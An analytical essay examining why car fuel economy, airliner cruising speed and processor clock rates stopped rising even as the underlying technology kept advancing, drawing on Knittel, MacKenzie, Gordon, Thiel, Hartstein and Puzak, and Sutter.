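The equation describes the cars a maker could build, and makers chose among them based on what buyers would pay for. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year at 20 miles per gallon burns 600 gallons. By Knittel's elasticity for cars, 10 percent more horsepower adds about 15 gallons a year, which costs the driver $23 with petrol at $1.50 a gallon and $46 at $3. If the extra acceleration is worth $30 a year to this driver, a maker that wants the sale should offer the more powerful car when petrol is cheap and the thriftier one when it is expensive.

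The real price of petrol fell by 30 percent between 1980 and 2004, which reduced the pressure on carmakers to improve fuel economy. The other pressure came from the federal Corporate Average Fuel Economy standards, which set a minimum average for the vehicles each company sells. The standard for cars rose from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985, but did not rise between 1990 and Knittel's study. The standard for light trucks, which included sport utility vehicles, was only 20 miles per gallon in 1990 and rose by about 10 percent over the same period. So many families replaced saloons with sport utility vehicles that the average requirement across all sales hardly changed after 1983.

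A fixed standard can keep fuel economy flat by itself. Suppose a company would sell faster cars with worse fuel economy if the standard allowed it. When its engineers improve the engine, the company can stay at the legal minimum and use the whole improvement to make its cars faster. It will do the same the following year, so fuel economy stays at the minimum however fast the technology advances.

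The Honda Accord, one of the few models on sale throughout the period, gained over 50 percent in weight and nearly tripled in horsepower between 1980 and 2006. Its fuel economy rose in the early 1980s, when petrol was expensive and the standards were tightening, and later slipped back. Knittel's draft also compares the Accords that Honda offered in the United States and Britain in 2009. American buyers could choose engines of 177 or 271 horsepower. In Britain, where petrol cost much more, the choices were 154 and 170 horsepower, or a diesel with 148. Honda had the same technology available for both markets and sold more powerful engines where fuel was cheaper. The automatic petrol versions achieved 24 and 22 miles per gallon in America and 31 and 27 in Britain, after conversion to American gallons, but this gap is only suggestive because the two countries test cars differently.

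Expensive petrol later led American buyers to choose more efficient vehicles. Between 2004 and 2008, the price of petrol rose by more than 70 percent and the fuel economy of new vehicles rose by roughly 10 percent. Fuel economy has kept rising since. The EPA reports a record average of 27.2 miles per gallon for the 2024 model year, up 41 percent on 2004, with horsepower up 23 percent and weight up 6 percent. Light trucks made up 66 percent of production for the 2024 model year. Without battery-electric vehicles and plug-in hybrids, the average would have been 25.6 miles per gallon, still well above the average for any year before 2004.

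Cheap petrol and static standards may also have slowed fuel-saving technology itself. Knittel's $T_t$ for cars grew by about 2.7 percent a year in the 1980s and 1.5 percent a year from 1990 to 2006, so someone who said in 2000 that this technology was advancing more slowly than before would have been correct. The annual growth of $T_t$ was correlated with the price of petrol (0.71) and with increases in the standard for cars (0.64). Newell and colleagues found that the overall rate of innovation in air conditioners did not respond to energy prices. Both results can be right, because $T_t$ measures only what engineers did for fuel use at a given weight and power. It would grow more slowly if they turned to comfort or safety, even if they were inventing as much as ever.

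### How well the estimate holds up

Knittel's equation leaves out cost, so if makers spent more on fuel-saving parts for each car in 2006 than in 1980, some of the apparent progress was just extra spending. Knittel checked this by adding each car's inflation-adjusted list price to the equation, which lowered $T_{2006}$ for cars only from 0.511 to 0.500. Using price relative to other cars of the same year gave 0.483. A version that compared ordinary and luxury brands from the same five manufacturers gave 0.460, still a gain of 58 percent. List price is a rough measure of spending on engines, because it also covers leather seats and profit, but a large hidden rise in spending would probably have changed the estimates more than this.

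The equation also assumes that the trade-offs stayed the same for 26 years. When Knittel fixed them at their values for 1980 to 1982, he got 0.427 from the simple form of the equation and 0.618 from a more flexible one. He then dropped the equation's fixed form and matched each car from 2006 with the four most similar cars from 1980, which gave 0.477. These results are equivalent to gains of 53 to 86 percent, so the gain was clearly large, but its size depends quite a lot on the method.

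MacKenzie (2013), in *Fuel Economy Regulations and Efficiency Technology Improvements in U.S. Cars Since 1975*, repeated Knittel's analysis with data from the EPA. MacKenzie used an equation much like Knittel's and found a gain of 0.503 between 1980 and 2006, against 0.512 in the closest of Knittel's versions. The check isn't wholly independent, because Knittel sat on the committee for this doctoral thesis, but MacKenzie used a different data source and criticised Knittel's approach.

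MacKenzie objects that drivers buy acceleration, space and features rather than horsepower and weight, and that makers had learned to supply these with less power and less weight. Cars of the 2000s accelerated 20 to 30 percent faster than 1970s cars with similar specifications. If makers had not added size and equipment, lighter materials and designs, such as front-wheel drive and bodies without a separate frame, would have cut the average new car's weight by about 650 kilograms, or 40 percent, between 1975 and 2009. Knittel held weight and horsepower constant, which hides both improvements.

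MacKenzie therefore replaced horsepower with the time a car takes to reach 60 miles per hour, added interior space, and estimated fuel used per mile. A further step allowed for the weight that makers could have saved:

$$\frac{gpm_t^{\text{potential}}}{gpm_0} = e^{T_t}\left(\frac{IWT_t}{IWT_0}\right)^{\beta_1}$$

Here $gpm$ is gallons per mile, so $T_t$ is now negative when technology improves. $IWT_0$ is the weight of the average car in the starting year, and $IWT_t$ is what a car of the same size and equipment would weigh if built with the methods of year $t$. In one version of the model $\beta_1$ is 0.686, so a car 40 percent lighter would use about 70 percent as much fuel per mile ($0.6^{0.686} \approx 0.70$). Lighter construction would have raised miles per gallon by about 42 percent before counting any improvement in the engine.

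MacKenzie concludes that the fuel economy of new cars could have tripled between 1975 and 2009 if performance, size and features had not changed. Progress averaged 5 percent a year up to 1990 and 2 percent a year afterwards. Over the years Knittel studied, those rates compound to just over a doubling, whereas Knittel found a gain of about two thirds. One would expect his figure to be lower if his list of attributes was too short.

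The larger figure also has a weakness. It relies on a 40 percent saving in weight, which MacKenzie built up from estimates of what each material and design change saves rather than from a regression, so errors in those estimates would affect the result. The hypothetical car also probably could not be sold today, because some of the equipment it lacks is safety gear that the law now requires. Knittel similarly cautions that his own counterfactuals describe what makers could have built and do not predict what people would have bought.

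MacKenzie and Heywood (2015), in *Quantifying efficiency technology improvements in U.S. cars from 1975–2009*, acknowledge that published estimates of how fast efficiency technology improved vary widely. One review that MacKenzie cites found figures from 1.0 to 3.8 percent a year, most of them between 1.5 and 2.2. MacKenzie and Heywood also note that, at any of the rates estimated earlier, technical progress alone seems too slow to meet the American standards for 2025. Using the gains for fuel economy instead of power would have helped carmakers meet a tougher standard, but it would still have been difficult.

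### Who thought cars had stopped improving

Researchers who studied the flat fuel economy figures mostly understood them. In *Energy Efficiency, Fuel Economy, and Policy Implications*, Lutsey and Sperling (2005) observed that vehicles had become larger, heavier and quicker over 20 years while fuel economy had not improved. They concluded that innovation was not lagging and that makers were using it for purposes other than fuel economy. NBER's *Automobiles on Steroids* (2009), a general-reader summary of Knittel's draft, described fuel economy as "stagnant despite apparent technological advances".

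Sivak and Tsimhoni (2009), in *Fuel efficiency of vehicles on U.S. roads*, came closer to claiming stagnation. They used distance driven and fuel burned to calculate the average fuel economy of all vehicles on the road, old and new. It was 14 miles per gallon in 1923, 11.9 in 1973, 16.9 in 1991 and 17.2 in 2006, and they described the improvements after 1991 as small. That is accurate for miles per gallon, but their title uses "fuel efficiency" for what the National Academies call fuel economy. A reader who took the phrase in the Academies' sense would think the technology had hardly advanced since 1991.

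No prominent commentator seems to have claimed that car engineering had stalled. The American car is therefore a well-measured example of producers optimising something other than the tracked number, but not of observers mistaking a flat number for a lack of progress. The other attributes were probably too visible for that mistake to catch on. The EPA's reports list weight, horsepower and acceleration alongside miles per gallon, and anyone who replaced a 1981 car with a 2004 one could feel the difference when joining a motorway.

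## Travel speed as evidence that progress ended

Travel speed, unlike fuel economy, has led to a prominent claim of stagnation. Airliners cruise no faster than they did in 1958, and the investor Peter Thiel and the economist Robert Gordon both treat this as a sign that technological progress outside computing has slowed.

### What Thiel and Gordon wrote

In *The End of the Future*, an essay for National Review, Thiel (2011) offered travel speed as the most literal example of progress falling short: "We are no longer moving faster." He described centuries of acceleration, from sailing ships to railways to cars and aircraft, and wrote that the trend "reversed with the decommissioning of the Concorde in 2003". He also mentioned the airport security delays that followed the September 2001 attacks.

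Thiel was comparing progress with what he called the "admittedly lofty hopes" of the 1950s and 1960s, and he claimed a shortfall in many domains, but not all. Pollack's blog post *Whither Hence?* (2011) reprints further passages in which Thiel exempts computers and responds to the usual explanation for slower travel, that fuel is expensive. Thiel argued that expensive fuel results from a larger failure to innovate in energy.

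Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, proposed that rapid economic growth might have been a one-time event, an idea with "no better illustration than transport speed". Until 1830 people and goods moved no faster than "the hoof and the sail". Speed then rose steadily until the Boeing 707 arrived in 1958. Gordon found no increase since, and noted that aircraft now fly a little slower to save fuel. He listed speed, indoor temperature and the move to cities as improvements that could happen only once.

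Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) repeats the point. In an edited extract, he marvelled that little more than a century separated the first primitive railways from the 707 flying near the speed of sound, and complained that air travel had since become less comfortable (Gordon 2016, *The end of economic growth*). He still expected progress to continue, and forecast that output per hour would grow 1.20 percent a year from 2015 to 2040. That is close to the 1.38 percent a year that the United States had averaged since 1970, leaving out the unusually good decade from 1994 to 2004 (Gordon 2016, *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*).

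In a later review of Ross Douthat's *The Decadent Society*, Thiel gave the 707 a cruising speed of 977 kilometres per hour and Boeing's 737 MAX a speed of 839, a fall of 14 percent. Gordon's figure for the 707 is 550 miles per hour, or 885 kilometres per hour, which would make the fall only 5 percent. Thiel probably compared the 707's top speed with the 737 MAX's normal cruising speed. Sound travels at about 1,060 kilometres per hour at the height where airliners usually cruise. Thiel's figure for the 737 MAX is 79 percent of that, which is ordinary for an airliner, but his figure for the 707 is 92 percent.

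Ammous, an economist at the Lebanese American University, made the bluntest claim of stagnation. He acknowledged that flying had become safer, cheaper and more widespread, but described the state of the art in aviation as receding because flights took longer than they used to. He found it strange that jet makers weren't even exploring ways to go faster.

### How an airline picks a speed

Their lack of interest is less strange given the costs that airlines, the makers' customers, are trying to minimise. In slides on aviation emissions, Edwards lists the costs other than fuel that depend on time as crew, maintenance, depreciation and delays. Flying faster reduces these costs but burns more fuel.

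Let $t$ be the length of a flight in minutes, $c$ the cost of each extra minute, $p$ the price of a kilogram of fuel and $F(t)$ the fuel needed to complete the trip in that time. The airline wants to minimise

$$C(t) = c\,t + p\,F(t)$$

At the minimum, shortening the flight by another minute would cost exactly as much in fuel as it saved in time:

$$-F'(t) = \frac{c}{p}$$

The ratio $c/p$ is the *cost index*. In these units it is the number of kilograms of fuel worth burning to save a minute. Boeing uses dollars per hour over cents per pound (Roberson 2007, *Fuel Conservation Strategies*). The crew enter the airline's chosen index into the flight management computer, which combines it with aircraft performance data to work out the most economical speed.

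Suppose an airline flies a 4,000-kilometre route and each minute of flight costs it $25. The fuel quantities below are invented, but as on a real aircraft, each extra minute saved takes more fuel than the last.

| Flight time (minutes) | Average speed (km/h) | Fuel (kg) | Extra fuel per minute saved (kg) | Total cost, fuel at $0.70/kg | Total cost, fuel at $1.20/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 800 | 12,000 | – | $15,900 | $21,900 |
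| 295 | 814 | 12,050 | 10 | $15,810 | $21,835 |
| 290 | 828 | 12,150 | 20 | $15,755 | **$21,830** |
| 285 | 842 | 12,300 | 30 | **$15,735** | $21,885 |
| 280 | 857 | 12,500 | 40 | $15,750 | $22,000 |

With fuel at 70 cents a kilogram, the cost index is about 36. It is worth burning an extra 30 kilograms to save a minute, but not 40, so the best flight takes 285 minutes. At $1.20 a kilogram, the index falls to about 21 and the best flight takes 290 minutes. The higher fuel price lowers the best speed from 842 to 828 kilometres per hour.

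Those two prices are roughly what airlines paid in 2025 and expected to pay in 2026. The flight-planning company Jeppesen (2026) cites an International Air Transport Association forecast that jet fuel would average $152 a barrel in 2026, nearly 70 percent more than the year before. In May, when fuel cost two to four times as much as a year earlier, Aircraft IT's *When Every Fuel Drop Counts* (2026) advised airlines to lower their cost index.

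Airlines have slowed down to save fuel before. In 2008, Northwest Airlines saved 162 gallons a flight between Minneapolis and Paris by flying 10 miles per hour slower (Kahn and Nickelsburg, 2016, *An Economic Analysis of U.S Airline Fuel Economy Dynamics*). Over about 4,200 miles, that adds roughly nine minutes. With fuel at $3 a gallon, flying slower saved money if each extra minute in the air cost Northwest less than about $55.

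Kahn and Nickelsburg also used US airlines' filings from 1991 to 2015 to estimate that speed falls by about 1.1 percent when the fuel cost of carrying a passenger a mile rises by 10 percent. This is weak evidence about how fuel prices affect speed, because their equation has a separate constant for each airline in each quarter, which removes the effect of any price change across an airline's whole fleet. The estimate therefore rests on differences between types of aircraft, and the types that burn more fuel per passenger-mile may be slower for other reasons.

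The cost index can explain only small differences in speed. *Cost Index*, a reference article for pilots and controllers, describes an airline whose Airbus A320s normally use an index of about 9 and cruise at Mach 0.76, or 76 percent of the speed of sound. When a flight is late, the crew may raise the index to 50, which raises the cruising speed to Mach 0.79. The aircraft flies only 4 percent faster, even though the higher index means the airline is willing to burn more than five times as much fuel to save a minute.

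Airlines don't fly as slowly as they can, either. A University of Cambridge study reported by Fortune (2025) found that flying about 15 percent slower would save 5 to 7 percent of fuel and add around 50 minutes to a transatlantic trip. An airline consultant quoted in The Moscow Times warned that slower flights can raise labour and maintenance costs, and the newspaper noted that an aircraft starts to burn more fuel below a certain speed.

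### The barrier near the speed of sound

Speed responds so little to the cost index because air resistance rises steeply just above normal cruising speed. Pressure waves travel at the speed of sound, so ahead of a slower aircraft they start to move the air aside before the wing arrives. But air accelerates over the curved top of the wing, so some of it can exceed the speed of sound while the aircraft is flying at Mach 0.8. A shock wave, an abrupt jump in pressure, forms where this air slows down again. The shock turns some of the air's kinetic energy into heat and can make the flow behind it break away from the wing.

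Engineers call the extra resistance *wave drag*. Ordinary air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, but wave drag rises from almost nothing to a large part of the total within a few hundredths of a Mach number. Swept-back wings and better wing shapes only slightly raise the speed at which this happens, and most large jets still cruise between Mach 0.78 and 0.85.

An aircraft can fly beyond the speed of sound if its owner accepts the cost. In level flight, lift $L$ equals the weight $W$, and thrust equals the drag $D$. The work needed to cover each kilometre is therefore proportional to

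$$D = \frac{W}{L/D}$$

A large subsonic airliner produces about 17 units of lift for each unit of drag. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that cruised at Mach 2, produced about 7, so it needed about 2.4 times as much work to move the same weight the same distance. Its engines were very efficient at that speed, which offset some of this, but fuel still made up about half of its maximum take-off weight.

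Concorde burned 70 to 80 tonnes of fuel on a flight from London to New York. It had only about 100 seats, so it used roughly three quarters of a tonne per seat, three to five times as much as a jumbo jet of its day. The flight took three hours instead of about seven. Even if the extra fuel was only half a tonne per seat, it would cost $350 at 70 cents a kilogram and $600 at $1.20. Each passenger would pay $90 to $150 in fuel for every hour saved, before the higher costs of building and maintaining the aircraft.

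In the late 1990s a return ticket on Concorde between New York and London cost about $8,000, many times the cheapest fare on an ordinary jet. British Airways made money on Concorde for years, but only after the British and French governments had absorbed the cost of developing it.

The law also restricted where Concorde could earn money. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because people on the ground hear the aircraft's shock wave as a boom. The ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and Concorde didn't have the range to cross the Pacific without stopping. Only 14 entered airline service, far too few to recover the development costs. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban. Overland routes could let a manufacturer sell many more supersonic aircraft and spread its costs over them, but each would still use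 more fuel per passenger than a subsonic one.

### What airlines bought instead

While speed stayed flat, airliners began using much less fuel. Kahn and Nickelsburg cite a comparison in which an Airbus A320 emits 59 percent as much carbon dioxide during take-offs and landings as the Boeing 727-200 that United Airlines flew before it. Emissions are proportional to fuel burned, and both aircraft typically seat about 150, so fuel burn per seat in those phases fell by about 41 percent. The comparison leaves out cruising, where the saving may differ.

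In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound and 15 to 20 percent faster than other jets. Airlines were more interested in low running costs, so Boeing dropped the project in late 2002 and put much of the technology into what became the 787. Boeing promised that the 787 would fly at ordinary speeds and burn about 20 percent less fuel than similar aircraft. Contrary to Ammous's picture, a manufacturer had tried to sell speed, but its customers preferred to use the same technical gain to cut running costs.

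The real price of flying a mile fell greatly before 1978 as airliners became larger and more efficient, according to a summary of Gordon's book in Resilience's *Anti-progress* (2017). The Boeing 707 was already in service by 1958, so much of that improvement came after speed had stopped rising, and an observer who watched only speed would have missed it. Macmillan's *16.10 Business Case*, from an economics textbook, similarly notes that a 707 looks ordinary today, but that small changes passengers hardly notice can add up to huge effects.

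The period since 1978 is less clear. Gordon found almost no further decline in the real price per mile after the United States deregulated its airlines that year. He also estimated that cramped seats and new charges for meals and bags amounted to a hidden price rise of 24 percent between 2008 and 2014. If he is right, passengers gained little in price or comfort from the later savings in fuel. They did gain in safety, which the price per mile doesn't measure.

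### How much of the argument survives

Passengers do value time. Gordon (1992), in *Productivity in the Transportation Sector*, valued the time that air travel saved Americans in 1989 at four times the revenue of domestic airlines. The cost index includes passengers' time only so far as it affects the airline's own costs. If 150 passengers each value an hour at $40, a minute is worth $100 to them together, four times what it costs the airline in the example above. An airline that counted both its own time costs and its passengers' would choose the fastest flight in the table even with fuel at $1.20. But that flight is only ten minutes shorter, so airlines' neglect of passengers' time cannot explain why speed has been flat for more than 60 years.

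Further increases in speed also save less time than earlier ones did. A journey of 2,500 miles takes about 42 hours at 60 miles per hour and four and a half at 550. Doubling that speed would save a little over two hours, and passengers would still have to get to the airport and through security. Resilience reports Gordon's estimate that security checks since 2001 waste 200 million hours of passengers' time a year. Shorter queues would make journeys quicker without any change to the aircraft.

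Thiel and Gordon could fairly argue that airlines turned to economy because speed had become too expensive. The steep rise in drag supports them. An A320 flying 10 percent faster than Mach 0.79 would be at Mach 0.87, where wave drag is severe, so speeds have stayed flat because of a real limit as well as a choice. Better engines make every flight cheaper, but they don't remove the extra cost of going faster. Thiel's point about energy also has some merit, since much cheaper fuel would make supersonic travel affordable to more people, though it would not have made Concorde quiet enough to fly over cities.

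Gordon can also argue that the improvements that replaced speed were worth less. Fuel was about a quarter of American airlines' operating costs in 2014. If older aircraft would have burned about 1.7 times as much (1/0.59), the saving is about 15 percent of total costs. That is a real gain, but a traveller would hardly compare it with crossing a continent in hours instead of days. The general objection that some measure is always improving rests on the same point, and it has some force in aviation.

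Thiel and Gordon both used evidence besides speed. Thiel called the stagnation of real wages since 1973 the most important economic development of recent times. Gordon's main evidence is productivity. American output per hour grew by 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. He attributes the difference to *total factor productivity*, which Modica (2017), in *Productivity and progress*, describes as the part of output that does not come from adding capital and labour. Total factor productivity grew almost three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as it did afterwards. These statistics miss many improvements in quality, but Gordon argues that they missed more before 1970, in which case the true slowdown was even larger.

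Speed therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Thiel and Gordon used it to make. Subsonic jets reached a plateau in speed around 1958, and when Concorde retired, passengers lost the only faster service they could buy. That doesn't show that aviation technology had stalled, and the falling fares of the following two decades are good evidence that it had not. A broader slowdown in American productivity is well supported, but mostly by evidence unrelated to aircraft. Gordon estimated that the time saved by flying in 1989 was worth four times domestic airline revenue and 3.5 percent of national output, so that revenue was about 0.9 percent of output. Even if airlines had doubled their productivity between 1970 and 2014, they would have added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to national growth, while growth in output per hour had slowed by 1.2 points.

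## Why processor clock rates stopped rising

Processor clock rates hit a barrier in 2004 because of heat, much as airliners stopped getting faster at the point where air resistance climbs steeply. Intel had raised the clock rate of its PC chips from 5 megahertz in 1979 to 3.8 gigahertz, an average rise of about 30 percent a year, and then cancelled the next faster model. The cancellation ended 25 years of increases, at least for the time being, according to Gruener in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*.

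Speed depends on both the clock rate and the number of instructions completed per cycle, so a chip can get faster while its clock rate stays flat. Its maker can also put several processors, or *cores*, on one chip, which helps if there is enough separate work to keep them busy.

Clock rate had been the largest single source of gains in processor performance. In *The End of Moore’s Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, Hennessy (2019) traced 40 years of gains to four sources. Handling longer numbers at once gave a factor of about 4, overlapping the work on different instructions gave 10 to 20, and multiple cores gave about 32. Raising clock rates from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz gave more than 1,300. Multiplied together, the four give a factor of roughly two or three million, and clock rate accounts for about half of that on a logarithmic scale.

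### Deeper pipelines

Clock rates rose partly because smaller transistors switch faster and partly because of *pipelining*, which organises a processor like an assembly line. The processor divides the work on each instruction into stages and moves every instruction forward one stage per cycle, so it works on many instructions at once. With more stages, each has less to do, so the clock can run faster.

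Dividing a pipeline into more, shorter stages has two drawbacks. The delay of the latches, small circuits that hold intermediate results between stages, doesn't shrink with the stages. Instructions also depend on one another. A program may do one thing if a number is positive and another if it is negative, and the processor often has to guess which before it has finished computing the number. If it guesses wrong, it discards the instructions that followed and refills the pipeline, which wastes more cycles when the pipeline is longer.

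Hartstein and Puzak, two researchers at IBM, put both costs into a model in 2002. For a processor that starts one instruction per cycle, the average time per instruction is

$$T = o + \frac{t}{p} + h(op + t)$$

Here $p$ is the number of stages, $t$ is the total time the logic needs for one instruction, and $o$ is the time each latch adds. The stall factor $h$ is the number of stalls per instruction multiplied by the average fraction of the pipeline that each stall holds up. The equation is easier to read after factoring:

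$$T = (1 + hp)\left(o + \frac{t}{p}\right)$$

The second bracket is the length of a clock cycle, which falls as stages are added. The first is the average number of cycles per instruction, which rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the number of stages that minimises $T$:

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{t}{ho}}$$

Engineers often measure such delays in multiples of the time an inverter, a simple logic gate, takes to drive four copies of itself. In these units, Hartstein and Puzak used $t = 140$ and $o = 2.5$. If $h$ is 0.1, the best number of stages is $\sqrt{560}$, or about 24.

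| Stages | Cycle time | Instructions per cycle | Time per instruction | Clock rate (24 stages = 100) | Performance (24 stages = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.0 | 0.56 | 36.0 | 42 | 79 |
| 12 | 14.2 | 0.45 | 31.2 | 59 | 91 |
| 24 | 8.3 | 0.29 | 28.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 48 | 5.4 | 0.17 | 31.4 | 154 | 90 |

Going from 24 stages to 48 raises the clock rate by 54 percent but lowers performance by about 10 percent. The 12-stage chip slightly outperforms the 48-stage chip, whose clock runs 2.6 times as fast, so anyone who chose between them by clock rate alone would pick the worse one. Real processors of the period completed more instructions per cycle than these chips because they could start several at once. Hartstein and Puzak's full equation accounts for this, which moves the best design towards fewer stages.

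Chip designers were nearing the best pipeline depth by 2004. According to the US National Research Council's report *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the clock cycle shrank from 60 to 90 FO4 inverter delays, a standard unit of circuit delay, at the end of the 1980s to between 12 and 25 in 2003 and 2004. In *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage*, Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues put the best amount of logic per stage at 6 to 8 of these units. They also found that clock rates had risen by nearly 40 percent a year for a decade, with smaller transistors and deeper pipelines contributing equally.

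Adding about 2 units for the latches makes a cycle of 8 to 10 units. The designs with the fastest clocks had cycles of 12 units, so deeper pipelining could have raised their clock rates by another 20 to 50 percent before their performance began to fall. That equals one to two and a half years of growth at the old pace. Pipelining, one of the two sources of rising clock rates, would therefore soon have run out even if chips had produced no heat.

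### What the extra stages cost in power

They did produce heat, and a deeper pipeline produces more of it. Whenever a logic gate switches, it uses energy in proportion to its *capacitance*, which measures how much charge it must move, and to the square of the voltage. If the gates switch $f$ times a second, the power is proportional to

$$P = C V^2 f$$

Adding stages raises $f$ directly and also raises $C$, because the chip needs more latches. Hartstein and Puzak later added power to their model and assumed that the number of latches grows slightly faster than the number of stages, as $p^{1.1}$. If the latches account for most of the power and the voltage stays the same, the example works out as follows.

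| Stages | Performance | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79 | 12 |
| 12 | 91 | 27 |
| 24 | 100 | 100 |
| 48 | 90 | 330 |

Halving the pipeline from 24 stages to 12 reduces performance by 9 percent and power by 73 percent, assuming that every latch uses power on every cycle. If designers switch off idle parts, the 12-stage chip would use about 58 percent less power than the 24-stage chip, which is still worth the lost performance.

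The best number of pipeline stages depends on how much a designer cares about power. Hartstein and Puzak simulated 55 programs and found that the best depth for speed alone averaged 22 stages. When they scored each design by performance cubed divided by power, the best depth was about 8. They cubed performance because a designer can slow any chip's clock and lower its voltage at the same time, which cuts power by roughly the cube of the slowdown. This would raise plain performance per watt even though the design was no better. In their model, performance per watt is also highest with no pipeline.

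Engineers hadn't agreed on which score to use, and the best pipeline depth is quite sensitive to the assumed growth in latches. But however they counted power, the best design had fewer stages than the one that maximised speed.

### How voltage stopped falling

Heat had been manageable for decades because each new generation of transistors used much less energy. Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out why in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a chip by a factor $k$, typically 1.4, and reduce the voltage by the same factor. Then $k^2$ times as many gates fit in the same area, each can switch $k$ times as often, and the capacitance of each falls to $1/k$. The heat from a given area changes by a factor of

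$$\underbrace{k^2}_{\text{gates}} \times \underbrace{k}_{\text{clock rate}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}}_{\text{capacitance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{k^2}}_{\text{voltage squared}} = 1$$

Twice as many gates run 40 percent faster without giving off more heat in total. If the voltage stays the same, the last term disappears and the product is $k^2$, so the same area of chip gives off twice as much heat as in the previous generation.

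The voltage stopped falling because of how a transistor switches off. It raises an energy barrier against electrons, but electrons in a warm chip have a spread of energies, and a few always get over. The height of the barrier is the *threshold voltage*, and leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that engineers take off it. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter. Lowering the threshold to 400 millivolts would multiply the leakage by ten thousand.

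By the 90-nanometre generation, which Intel was introducing in 2004, leakage had grown enough to affect a chip's total power. Lowering the supply voltage while keeping the threshold voltage fixed would have slowed the transistors, because their speed depends on the gap between the two, so both voltages nearly stopped falling.

This is a physical limit for transistors that use this kind of barrier, because the spread of electron energies depends on temperature, not on the chip's design. Refrigerating the chip would help, but the National Research Council judged that the cost usually far exceeds the benefit, except perhaps in very large computing centres.

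By then, chips were already using about as much power as air cooling can remove. Their power had been rising since the 1980s, in part because designers raised clock rates faster than shrinking transistors alone allowed, and it levelled off near 130 watts. According to Intel's design data, leaving aside the gains from better manufacturing, a Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as Intel's 486, a chip from 1989, but used 23 times the power, or about 4 times as much energy per instruction.

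If a chip needs 10 percent more voltage to run 10 percent faster, its power rises by a factor of $1.1^3$, an increase of about a third. A 130-watt chip would then need about 173 watts, more than a fan could cool. A few years earlier, the next generation of transistors would have let a maker raise the clock rate by 40 percent with no extra power. The power needed for each additional megahertz had risen very steeply, as one would expect at a limit.

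### Intel's change of plan

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, its next Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a server chip built on the same design. An Intel spokesman told eWeek that the company could now bring forward its dual-core chips, so it made no sense to have customers standardise on Tejas first. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to difficulty making high-frequency chips with the new 90-nanometre process. MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004) quoted John Markoff's report in the New York Times that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall".

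Intel's explanation and the journalists' are compatible, since a chip maker that couldn't raise the clock rate would use its extra transistors for a second core. But Intel was reluctant to describe it that way. A critic quoted in Internet News' *Intel's Menu Chocked with Dual-Core, Mobile Chips* pointed out that Intel's president, Paul Otellini, had denied any power problem with the new process while also speaking of a "power wall".

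In a September 2004 speech, Otellini still promised developers higher clock rates over time (*Keynote Transcript*, 2004). Intel had already postponed its 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 until 2005, and it cancelled the chip within weeks of the speech.

The case for two cores comes from the same power equation. Suppose slowing the clock by 20 percent lets a designer lower the voltage by 20 percent too. The core then uses $0.8^3$, or about 51 percent, of its former power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can do up to 1.6 times as much work. But a program that can use only one core runs 20 percent slower.

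Customers had also begun to want more than clock speed. Clark's 2003 Wall Street Journal article *Change of Pace*, headlined "In Chips, Speed Isn't Everything", linked Intel's recovery to wireless products and longer laptop battery life. According to E-Commerce Times' *Intel Shifts to Dual-Core Processor Strategy*, Intel was moving from the power-hungry Pentium 4 line to the design of its laptop chip, the Pentium M. Otellini, who had an obvious interest in drawing attention away from clock speed, called megahertz a "surrogate measure" of performance and observed that magazines now wrote about wireless, security and ease of use.

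Objectives also differed by market. A company running a large website mostly wants to handle as many requests as possible for what it spends on electricity, so it may prefer many slow cores to a few fast ones. A phone has to run on a few watts or it becomes too hot to hold. In both markets, a higher clock rate would have been a poor use of power even if designers could have supplied one.

### The end of the free lunch

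The best-known response was *The Free Lunch Is Over*, by the programmer Herb Sutter (2004). For decades, software had sped up whenever its users bought a new computer, with no effort from the people who wrote it. Sutter warned that this was ending: "CPU performance growth as we have known it hit a wall two years ago."

Sutter heavily qualified that sentence, which reads as a claim of stagnation when taken out of context. He expected transistor counts and total throughput to keep growing for some years, but complained that most existing programs would not benefit. They were *single-threaded*, which means they carried out one sequence of instructions at a time and could use only one core. Programmers would have to rewrite them to do several things at once, which is difficult and can introduce errors that show up only on certain machines.

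Some programs can't benefit much however well anyone rewrites them. If a fraction $s$ of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among $n$ cores, the program speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

Under Amdahl's law, a program that must do a tenth of its work in sequence runs 1.8 times as fast on 2 cores as on one, and 9.6 times as fast on 192. The speed-up stays below 10 however many cores are added.

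Sutter's evidence for the wall was weaker than his conclusion. He dated the wall from a chart of Intel's clock speeds, where the curve bent around the start of 2003, although he wrote that clock speed isn't necessarily even a good measure of performance. According to the National Research Council, single-program speed on standard benchmarks was still growing by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004. Sutter's date was therefore about a year early, but he was right about what came next.

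Sutter's best-remembered illustration also exaggerated the shortfall. He wrote that, on the trend before 2003, Intel should have been selling 10-gigahertz chips by early 2005. Intel had reached 2 gigahertz in August 2001, so reaching 10 would have required growth of nearly 60 percent a year. At the 40 percent that Hrishikesh and colleagues gave for the previous decade, Intel would have reached about 6.5 gigahertz. Sutter was probably extrapolating from the height of the megahertz race, when chip makers were adding pipeline stages quickly. Intel's actual chips were still far slower than either projection.

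Sutter exaggerated a little when he wrote that multiple cores would have nearly no impact on most current applications. A single-threaded program gains something from a second core if other software had been competing with it for the first. Sutter acknowledged this, joking that the extra core could run people's spyware. He was careful to limit most of his forecasts to the next few years.

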